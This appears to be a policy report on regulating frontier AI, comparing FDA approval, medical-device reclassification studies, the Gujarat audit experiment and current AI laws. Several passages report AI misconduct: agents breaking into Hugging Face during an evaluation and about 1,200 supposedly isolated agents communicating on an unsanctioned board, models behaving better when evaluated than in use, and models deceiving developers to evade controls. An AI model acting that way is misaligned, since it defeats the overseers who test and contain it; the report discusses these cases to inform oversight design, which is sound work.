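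Critics of the FDA argue that its officials have more to fear from approving a harmful drug than from delaying a useful one. NCPA's *FDA Interest vs Public Interest* summarizes the argument of Henry Miller of the Hoover Institution that a harmful approval brings attacks in the press and congressional inquiries, while hardly anyone notices a needless delay. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner in 1974, said he could not find any case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency's failure to approve a new drug, according to a column reposted as *the food and drug administrations* (2018). Patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug rarely know it. Drug companies do know, but they hesitate to antagonize the agency or alarm their investors, according to a Cato Institute article (2016).

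These critics mostly reason from incentives and do not measure how often each error happens. The incentives also change. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* concedes that AIDS patients, who were organized and vocal, did pressure the agency. ProPublica's *FDA repays industry by rushing risky drugs to market* reports that the FDA has been approving more new drugs and rejecting fewer. It quotes Daniel Carpenter, who cowrote the paper on an FDA for AI, as saying that officials "now have a built-in fear of over-regulation".

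For AI, delay could be the more visible error. Users would notice if a foreign company released a better model while a domestic company waited for permission. Harm from an approved model could be harder to trace, so officials might be too lenient.

### When the FDA relaxed its rules

American law sorts medical devices into three classes. A Class III device generally needs approval based on clinical evidence, which costs the company about $75 million on average. A Class II device usually has to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Clearance costs about $24 million and takes ten months. Most makers of Class I devices only have to register their factories. The cost figures come from a survey of mostly young companies.

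In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) examined what happened when the FDA moved a type of medical device into a less strictly regulated class. The agency moved 12 types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. It moved a larger group of low-risk types, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998. The main analysis leaves out Class III devices that the FDA moved at a company's request, because a company might ask for lighter rules when it has a new product ready.

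Rogers compared each device type that the FDA moved with three sets of others over the same years: types with similar earlier records that the FDA never moved, types that treat similar conditions at similar risk, and types that the FDA moved only later. The estimated effect of the move is the change in the moved type minus the change in the comparison types. Before the moves, the groups had followed similar trends. The table uses the matched comparison, which Rogers prefers. All figures are yearly averages for one type of device.

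| Outcome | Class III average before | Effect of move to Class II | Class II average before | Effect of move to Class I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.25 | +11.62 | 16.46 | +10.35 (not significant) |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.00 | – | – |
| New firms filing patents | 3.87 | +6.36 | 7.45 | +5.38 |
| Reports of hospitalization | 0.25 | +2.97 | 0.14 | −1.77 |
| Reports of life-threatening events | 0.07 | +0.67 (not significant) | 0.07 | −0.65 (weak) |
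| Reports of death | 0.08 | +0.89 (weak) | 0.21 | −0.43 (weak) |

"Weak" marks results that are significant only at the 10 percent level.

The move from Class III to Class II raised patenting by about 140 percent and submissions by about 315 percent. Submissions rose by roughly 850 percent among companies with the least FDA experience and by about 50 percent among those with the most, which suggests that strict approval had been keeping newcomers out.

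Rogers reports no significant rise in serious adverse events overall after this move. In the preferred comparison, however, reports of hospitalizations rose by almost three a year for each type of device, a statistically significant increase. The other two comparisons show increases of about the same size that are not significant. More people may simply have been using the devices, but Rogers could match only three of the 12 types to records of medical procedures, too few to check this. With so few types of device, the study cannot rule out a sizable increase in harm.

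The move from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on innovation, although the number of new firms filing patents rose by 72 percent. Procedures using the devices became about 27 percent cheaper. The estimate was 13 percent when human coders, rather than a language model, matched devices to procedures. Reports of hospitalization ended up 61 to 71 percent below the level the comparison devices implied.

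### Why less review might mean fewer accidents

In the 1990s, courts often rejected injured patients' state-law claims against makers of many Class II devices because the FDA had cleared the devices. Makers of Class I devices did not have this compliance defense, so moving a device to Class I exposed its maker to lawsuits as well as ending most review.

If lawsuits explain the improvement, it should be greatest at companies with enough money to pay damages. Rogers finds this pattern. Among the largest third of publicly traded companies, the chance of filing at least one patent that emphasized safety rose by more than 150 percent. Smaller companies responded less, and their serious accidents fell less. The share of claims against small companies that ended in bankruptcy also rose sharply, which is consistent with the judgment-proof problem.

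In 2015 the FDA also moved more than 200 types of device from Class II to Class I, but most had already lost their protection from lawsuits. Rogers finds no significant change in their safety, which suggests that the threat of damages caused the earlier improvement.

The dates leave some doubt about both findings. The Supreme Court weakened the compliance defense for Class II devices in 1996, so devices that moved in 1998 had already lost part of it. The adverse-event data end in 2019, four years after the 2015 change, but the larger decline after the 1990s moves took five to seven years to appear. Recall records for the 2015 group cover eight years and also show no change, but recalls in the 1990s group began to fall only after about seven years.

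If the explanation is right, giving approved AI developers a compliance defense as well as permission to sell would remove the kind of liability threat that seems to have made large device makers more careful. The defense might still be justified where approved products greatly benefit outsiders, as in the theory by Henry and colleagues, but lawmakers should expect it to weaken developers' incentives to be careful after release.

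### Doubts about the accident reports

In the table, reports of hospitalization fall by 1.77 a year from an average of 0.14. A count can't fall below zero, so the figure must mean that reports rose less than those for the comparison devices. Fiedler suggested a cause in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discussed an earlier version of the study. The FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, around the time many devices moved to Class I. If makers of the comparison devices had more accidents to report, the new reports would create a gap even if no device had become safer.

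Rogers accepts that the wider coverage probably enlarged the estimates but offers several checks. Serious reports from sources other than manufacturers also fell, as did the rate of accidents per procedure for the 15 Class I types with procedure data. Recalls eventually fell by about half, but recall records begin only in 2000, so they cannot show whether the groups were alike before the moves. Together, these checks make it unlikely that safety got worse, but the size of the improvement remains uncertain.

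Fiedler also doubted that the results apply widely, because the devices that moved out of Class III differed greatly from those that stayed. If the matched Class II devices were so similar, it was hard to see why the FDA had classified them differently. The overall gain to society was also unclear, partly because the earlier version valued companies' profits at 20 percent of the market value of their new patents without settling how to treat research costs.

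The study covers established products, because the FDA relaxes the rules for a device after years of use have shown how it fails. Rogers estimates that safety tends to worsen after a move from Class III to Class II if the type of device is less than about 30 years old, and to improve if it is older. For moves to Class I, the dividing line is about 63 years. These ages are approximate, because they come from lines fitted to scattered data. But no frontier model is close to either age, so the evidence for relaxing approval of old devices is of little use in deciding whether to exempt new AI models from approval.

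### New devices and the value of trials

In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) studied newer and riskier products called coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. Between 2004 and 2013, the European Union required a company to show that a stent was safe before selling it, while the United States also required the company to show that it was effective, which usually took a large clinical trial.

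| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents available to a doctor, on average | 39 | 11 |
| Share of stents with a published trial | 20% (sold only in the EU) | 85% |
| Patients in an average published trial | 280 (sold only in the EU) | 1,313 |

Stents sold in both Europe and the United States reached the United States ten months later. In return for the delay, doctors learned which stents worked. European hospitals came to use a stent more often and more consistently while an American trial of it was under way, but not when there was no such trial. Doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use, because nobody systematically linked the stents to patients' later outcomes.

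Grennan and Town put these benefits and costs into a model of the market and found American policy statistically indistinguishable from the best one. Europe could have gained 3 to 7 percent by testing more. It was also free riding on American trials, and welfare in Europe would have fallen by 6.4 percent if the United States had lowered its requirements to the European level. Test results are a public good among countries, so each regulator has some reason to leave the expensive testing to another. A country that approves AI models on another's evidence would have the same incentive.

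Both markets in the stent study required proof of safety, so the study cannot show what happens without any safety review. It does suggest that better monitoring after approval would make earlier release less risky. In the extreme case where monitoring was as informative as a trial and cost nothing extra, welfare would rise by 15 to 18 percent.

Lawsuits also slow the arrival of new products. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. A company facing a major group of lawsuits over one category of device was about 40 percent less likely to submit a new product in that category while the lawsuits lasted, which was about seven years on average. Other companies in the category also submitted fewer new products, but the drop was smaller. The effect did not spread to other categories, patenting did not fall,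 and submissions recovered soon after the lawsuits ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

Approval and liability also affect each other. After the Supreme Court confirmed in 2008 that the strictest form of FDA approval for medical devices blocks many claims under state law, litigation over devices approved that way fell. The FDA had also kept some accident reports for 100 categories of device in an undisclosed database, and Galasso and Luo found that the availability of public reports substantially affected the likelihood of lawsuits. A regulator that keeps AI incident reports secret could similarly weaken liability.

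### Proposals to license AI

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes two licenses for frontier AI. A deployment license would require a developer to show that a new model meets safety standards before releasing it widely. A development license would apply earlier. To get one, a developer might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of incidents and assess the risks before it starts a training run. Controls on development have precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they fly, and American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and admit inspectors.

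Anderljung and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, would reserve licensing for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that lighter rules could not control. In 2023 they thought licensing might be excessive for the models then available. Models have become far more capable since, so that judgment needs revisiting.

Malgieri and Pasquale focus mainly on AI in fields such as hiring, lending and policing. A company would have to show that its system is secure, nondiscriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. Permission would depend on the use. In one of their examples, software detects signs of Parkinson's disease from how people move a computer mouse. A health care provider could get a license to use it for early diagnosis, but a company that wanted to discriminate against the people the software identified could not.

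Malgieri and Pasquale also argue that banning a product late causes harm. When Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT in 2023, some users who had come to depend on them were distressed. In terms of Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, heavy everyday use raises the cost of reversal. License fees could pay for the regulator, which would turn the licensing system into an enforcement pool that every licensed company had to fund. They want licensing to supplement lawsuits and audits, not replace them.

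Other proposals borrow more directly from existing agencies. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a scheme where a developer needs approval before marketing a model, and in some cases before developing it, based on experiments with the model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws on aviation, drug and nuclear regulation and supports review at several stages, so that fewer new risks are discovered only after approval.

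### How a model differs from a drug

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that let approval work for drugs and ask whether frontier AI meets them. They stress that a poor fit today does not make approval impossible later.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The product is easy to define | A particular molecule | A model that others can retrain or build into larger systems |
| The responsible company is known | The company that applies for approval | A few original developers, but many businesses that adapt their models |
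| Tests can measure the risk | Trials count known side effects | Tests cover mainly the dangers that people have imagined |
| The regulator can see the testing | Human trials need permission | Developers do much of the testing internally and document it unevenly |
| Secret development is hard | Doctors and insurers deal in recognized products | Large training runs leave traces at data centers, but small ones may not |

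Testing is probably the most serious difficulty. Researchers in a drug trial give a known dose to people with a particular disease and look for familiar kinds of damage, such as liver failure. If none of n patients has a given side effect, the researchers can be 95 percent confident that it affects fewer than about 3 in n. An average FDA-approved stent trial has 1,313 patients, so the rate would be below about 0.2 percent.

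A widely used model may have to be much more reliable than that. If it answers a billion requests a day, one dangerous answer per million would mean 1,000 dangerous answers daily. By the same formula, ruling out that rate would take about three million test requests without a failure. Computers could run that many, but the result would hold only if the test requests resembled real ones, and criminals deliberately look for requests that the testers missed.

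Carpenter and Ezell warn that training could also encourage advanced models to behave better during evaluations than in actual use. Tests are also limited to what their designers imagine. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, supervisors ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Examining a model's internal workings and trying it out in realistic settings could catch some of what ordinary tests miss, but neither gives a regulator a probability of catastrophe.

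The burden of proof is harder to set if no available test can establish that a model is safe. A regulator that demands proof will then have to refuse every model, and one that accepts weaker evidence has to decide how much is enough. One option is a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. A safety case organizes the evidence and shows where it is missing, but can't supply what is missing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes growing interest in such arguments but notes that uncertainty about a model's later effects makes release decisions difficult.

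Better tests at release would not prevent harm that happens before it. A thief can copy an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug usually sits on a shelf. A development license can cover both theft and internal use, but the regulator grants it before the model exists. The regulator can judge only the company's precautions, such as its security and its plans for stopping a training run, so in practice it would be licensing the company more than approving the product.

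Models also change after approval, since a developer may update a model every few weeks and a customer can retrain it or connect it to new tools. Reviewing every change in full would be slow, but without any review a company could win approval for one model and sell another. For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA lets a company agree in advance on a plan that sets out which changes it may make and which will trigger a new review. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes these plans as the standout feature of the FDA's approach. They could work for routine updates to a frontier model that its developer runs on its own computers, but they would do much less for a model that anyone can download and alter. Most of the FDA's experience is also with narrow systems that its reviewers can still assess.

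An AI regulator would also have to monitor models after approving their release, a stage at which even the FDA is weaker. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of 85 studies that companies had promised to carry out after the FDA approved their drugs in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of these commitments. An AI regulator could avoid some of this by granting approval for a limited period, so that a developer that failed to produce the promised evidence would lose it.

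### Newcomers, delay and what regulators know

Opponents say approval protects large companies. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that large companies can afford lawyers and survive delays, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. The medical device evidence supports this objection, since inexperienced companies gained most when the FDA relaxed its rules.

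How much the cost of approval matters for AI depends on which developers the rule covers. The $75 million cost of a Class III approval would be 15 percent of annual revenue for a developer at California's $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for Google. It would ruin most start-ups, but few of them train frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers, and Malgieri and Pasquale would begin with the largest companies, such as those whose systems affect more than a million people. However, a company's size is an imperfect guide to the danger of its models. As training becomes cheaper, a small company may be able to build or modify a model with the same dangerous abilities, and an exemption would let it release that model without approval.

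Delay could cost even a large developer more than the fees. A wait of ten months, the average for a Class II device, might outlast a model's time at the frontier. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding up one model could slow progress across the whole economy. That overstates the usual case, because customers can keep using existing models while they wait and lose only the improvement. The loss could be large, though, if the regulator held back every new model at once.

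Another objection is that officials don't know enough to decide. In 2026, a White House process left Anthropic's Claude Fable unavailable for weeks. The Cato Institute complains that nobody knows what made the model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough. This is a strong argument against secret standards but a weaker one against approval in general, since the FDA holds its advisory committee meetings in public and publishes summaries of its decisions.

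Even with open procedures, a regulator needs its own expertise, because if it depends on developers to explain their models, it may come to share their views. Anderljung and colleagues recommend hiring specialists, consulting independent experts and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. There are far fewer AI companies to examine, though qualified examiners are also much scarcer.

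Carpenter and Ezell think that regulators could gradually acquire the knowledge they need. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became compulsory only in 1962, as the science of clinical trials improved. Reporting rules and voluntary tests could prepare for AI approval in the same way. But crises helped bring about the FDA's power to veto new drugs, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI disasters might leave a society unable to recover and apply the lesson.

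## Who pays and chooses the inspector

Regulators that cannot examine every company often rely on private auditors, whom the companies usually choose and pay. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers instead assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other experts recheck some of their work. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the dirtiest factories polluted less. The main proposals for auditing frontier AI developers would let developers choose their auditors and, in most cases, pay them.

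### Why company-paid auditors go easy

The regulator and the public need an accurate report, but an auditor that a company chooses and pays has good reason to report what the company wants to hear. The auditor may lose the client if its report is harsh, and may attract new ones if it is known to be lenient. Proper measurement also costs money, so an auditor willing to invent its results can charge less.

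Credit ratings have the same problem when the rated company pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research on two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business to lose.

Auditors have reputations to protect. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. But the risk of ruin didn't stop Andersen, and its punishment came only after Enron's investors had lost their money.

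Paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them to companies removes the conflict of interest, because a company cannot dismiss its auditor and the auditor earns the same fee whatever it reports. The company could still offer a bribe, so someone also has to check the auditor's work.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court set up an audit system for heavily polluting plants in 1996. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The rules already included safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports.

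The system still worked badly. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

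- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

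Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know that rechecks were possible. The table shows approximate shares of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the study's estimates for all pollutants.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
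| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, auditors misreported airborne particle readings. They reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit and that 73 percent were just below it, at 75 to 100 percent of the limit. The rechecks found that 59 percent of plants exceeded the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore came from firms behaving differently when their incentives changed, not from more honest firms signing up for the new system.

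About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of water pollution, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter, more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution changed little.

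The reduction also came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the average effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because accurate reports mattered most to the plants that stood to lose their power supply. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

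### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the parts together, so the experiment cannot show what paying auditors from a central fund would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Plants that chose their own auditors could still shop for a lenient one even if the fund paid the fee, and without rechecks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report.

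When the bonus began in the second year, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. But the researchers did not randomize the bonus's timing, so something else could have contributed.

The bonus alone would not have made honesty profitable, because visiting a plant and measuring its pollution properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees, while the highest and lowest rates of pay differed by only 17,500. Auditors probably also feared losing their certification or future work if a recheck exposed them.

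The experiment tested auditors who did not depend on the plants for payment. Because the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, the experiment did not test whether an industry would finance such a fund or try to control it. The researchers tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant, including pollution control equipment, and benefits of $7,300. They also warn that over a longer period the people doing the rechecks might begin to collude with the auditors.

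### When government inspectors visit

In a separate part of the Gujarat project, retired staff of the regulator carried out extra inspections at randomly chosen plants. According to preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), this raised inspections from about two to four a year per plant. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest that there were still several steps between an inspection and a penalty.

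Workplace inspections in the United States have had clearer effects. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state had randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar ones it had not. Injuries fell by about 9 percent after an inspection, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no effect on employment, sales or company survival.

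Workplaces were selected for inspection at random, but the comparison was not fully random. The researchers didn't know which workplaces had been in the original draw, so they chose a comparison group by matching on industry, region and other characteristics. A U.S. Department of Labor review therefore rated the evidence as moderate.

A later federal study avoided this problem by using an actual lottery to assign inspections among 13,251 dangerous workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that inspections reduced serious injuries by only about 4 percent over four years, a result just short of statistical significance. The true effect may be larger, because inspectors later visited 24 percent of the workplaces that the lottery had not selected.

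The published version, Johnson, Levine and Toffel's *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. Each inspection cost about $3,400, or around $1,400 per injury prevented. The agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where it expected inspections to prevent the most.

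Government inspectors can therefore make companies safer without measurable harm to their business, though the effect may be modest. None of these studies compares government inspectors with inspectors that employers hire. The studies also measure harms that are common enough to count. An AI inspectorate meant to prevent a rare catastrophe could not judge its success this way, so it would have to track things such as security failures and broken safety commitments.

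### Letting developers hire their own referees

Under several proposals, independent verification organizations would inspect frontier developers. The government would set safety goals and license private verifiers, which would compete to assess developers against those goals. Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than officials do and can update their methods faster. Fathom, the nonprofit that has promoted the idea most actively, says it takes no corporate donations.

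Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. A verifier that depends on repeat business has reason to be lenient, and competition would make this worse. The market would also be very small, and a verifier with two developers as clients would lose half its income if it upset one of them.

The best-known example is *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Rep. Trahan's office. The version introduced in July, which its sponsor has since revised, would require the largest developers to retain a licensed verifier. It includes parts of the Gujarat reform but omits the most important ones.

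| Gujarat's new system | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version |
|---|---|
| Researchers assign the auditor | The developer picks a licensed verifier |
| A central fund pays a fixed fee | No central fund; officials write conflict-of-interest rules |
| Experts recheck 20 percent of readings | Officials may order another assessment to validate findings |
| Accurate auditors earn more | Verifiers may lose their license if models they assessed prove unsafe |

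The bill also requires a separate annual audit of whether a developer follows its own safety plan. The developer may pay for this audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result. That rule would stop a developer from buying a favorable report, but the developer could still hire a more lenient auditor the following year.

Licensing verifiers and threatening to revoke their licenses may not be enough. Gujarat's old system did both, and auditors there still falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. AI verifiers would face closer scrutiny in some respects. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

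Weil doubts that the government could police verifiers well. Officials able to second-guess a verifier's technical judgments could do much of the verification themselves, which would remove the main reason to use private verifiers. A partial solution may be to hire other experts to repeat a sample of the measurements, as the researchers in Gujarat did. A second laboratory could likewise rerun a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons or whether users can get around its safeguards.

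Repeating a test works less well when the verifier's conclusion depends on judgment. Under the bill, a verifier must decide whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Two honest experts could disagree about that, so a difference between their reports would not show that either had been lenient. Rechecks would therefore be most useful for the facts behind a conclusion, such as test scores, security controls and incident records.

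A certifier can stay strict even when the companies it checks pay it. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products, and Weil thinks this works because the people who buy the products are also the ones at risk, so they want a certificate they can trust. Many victims of an AI cyberattack would never have bought anything from the developer, so customer demand gives weaker protection.

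Weil would have developers buy liability insurance and let the insurer act as verifier, because the insurer would have to pay for its mistakes. But Weil accepts that for the most extreme disasters an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. The July bill, by contrast, would protect verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct.

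The case for that protection is that few organizations would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. A small verifier couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so full liability would add little deterrence. But the bill could still give verifiers more reason to be careful by making them liable for an amount they could afford, such as several years' fees.

### Certificates that protect developers

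Some proposals would also offer developers a safe harbor, which protects a company from certain lawsuits if it meets an approved standard. An early version of California's SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from claims for harm.

Such a shield makes a lenient verifier more valuable to the developer. The developer in the earlier examples expected to pay $20 million a year in damages, so a certificate that blocked all those claims would be worth that much to it, whether or not the verifier had examined it properly. Like other compliance defenses, the shield would also give the developer less reason to do more than the standard requires.

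Weaker legal benefits reduce this problem but do not remove it. The Connecticut General Assembly's bill analysis (2026) describes a pilot program in which the state may approve up to five verification organizations. BABL AI, an auditing company, says the program starts on July 1, 2027. According to Weil, certification under the program would help a company in court without fully shielding it, so a judge could still consider whether the verifier had done its job.

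Sources disagree about whether California enacted SB 813. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed, but in October the Transparency Coalition listed it among the state's new laws. The coalition's description says a state agency convenes working groups to set standards for verifiers, and does not mention a liability shield. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from selling audits.

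### Who tests frontier models now

Outside organizations already test frontier models, mostly with the developers' consent. The British and American governments pay for their own testing bodies. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, relies mainly on donations. Developers also hire commercial firms to look for weaknesses before a release.

An inspector's access matters as much as its funding. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. An inspector limited to testing the finished product through its public interface would probably have missed this, because the evidence came from an internal evaluation.

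An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still depend on them for access. If a developer can turn away an evaluator after a critical report, the evaluator has a reason to soften the next one. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to give verifiers unredacted records and access to staff and systems, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. Verifiers would also have to disclose any significant limits on what they could see.

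Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict access, since a leaked document could help a thief or a rival. The bill would let them require the annual auditor to work on their premises and forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes. Those restrictions would make the audit harder for anyone else to recheck later, unless the developer had to preserve what the auditor saw.

### A fee, a levy or a public budget

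Who funds the inspectors affects which pressures they face.

| Source of money | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payment by each developer | Costs taxpayers nothing | Developers shop for leniency |
| Levy on all developers | No single developer controls the inspectors' income | The industry lobbies as a group for a small or weak inspectorate |
| Public budget | Inspectors have no commercial clients | Legislators cut funding or keep salaries too low to attract experts |

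A levy keeps an inspectorate's income independent of its verdict on any one company only if the legislature designs the levy carefully. Suppose the inspectorate receives a fixed percentage of the industry's revenue, and one developer earns 40 percent of that revenue. Suspending all of that developer's sales for a year could cost the inspectorate up to 40 percent of its income, which would give it a financial reason not to order the suspension.

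New York avoids this problem by charging large developers shares of the cost of administering the law. If one company stops paying, the state can in principle collect more from the others and keep the inspectors' budget the same. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also includes a compulsory fee, but that fee would cover only the cost of running a register of developers, not the verifiers' pay.

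Developers may still influence an inspectorate that they fund through a compulsory levy. Because only a handful of companies would pay, they could easily agree to lobby for a smaller budget or a friendlier director. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* shows that at least one leading developer supports mandatory audits. A company might support them because they reassure customers and bind its competitors, but even a lenient auditor could do both.

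Funding inspectors from a public budget removes their direct financial tie to the companies they inspect, and the American workplace inspections show that agencies can improve safety without charging those companies fees. But the extra inspections in Gujarat were also independent of the plants and achieved little. Publicly funded inspectors may still rely on developers for technical explanations or hope to work for them later.

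A government could combine a levy with the other parts of the Gujarat reform by collecting the money itself, assigning verifiers and choosing at random which of their tests to repeat. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, but frontier AI has too few qualified verifiers to copy the reform exactly. A new verifier also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year in such cases, though this gives the verifier and developer more time to become friendly.

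Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If five developers split a $100 million annual inspection budget equally, each would pay $20 million a year. The July bill's strictest tier covers companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. The inspection fee would add about 0.6 percent to that minimum.

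## How frontier AI law divides between the two approaches

Most frontier AI law in force in December 2026 requires developers to publish safety plans and report accidents, and penalizes them afterward if they don't. Neither California nor New York can block a model for being dangerous. But in June the federal government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market within hours, and OpenAI then held back its next release at the government's request. California took almost four months to sue OpenAI over a break-in by the company's agents. Three proposals in Congress would let a federal regulator block dangerous models, but none has become law.

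### State statutes

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only the state's Attorney General can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each.

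New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three statutes as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

California chose this design partly because it did not yet know what to require. As Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, governments risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. AEI supports the approach because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

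Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups consider this too weak. In a September letter to the Senate, they argued that companies cannot be trusted to set their own safety rules. They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

The $1 million limit applies to each violation, so a developer that committed ten violations could owe up to $10 million, about 2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company under the heavier duties. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law, which the company denied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). Private groups cannot take such complaints to court, so enforcement depends on whether the Attorney General thinks a penalty of that size is worth pursuing.

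The duty to report incidents also leaves out some near misses. Most of California's categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. An early federal draft did not require actual harm but left out this kind of deception, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

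### Fines and product liability in Europe

The EU AI Act has much larger fines. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. Models normally enter this category when their training exceeds 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their developers must notify the European Commission, test for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

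Under the EU AI Act, a developer does not need the European Commission's approval to release a model, but the Commission can tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. From August 2, 2026, the Commission can also fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Even if the Commission caught only one violation in ten, the expected fine could reach €60 million, enough to pay for a good deal of safety work.

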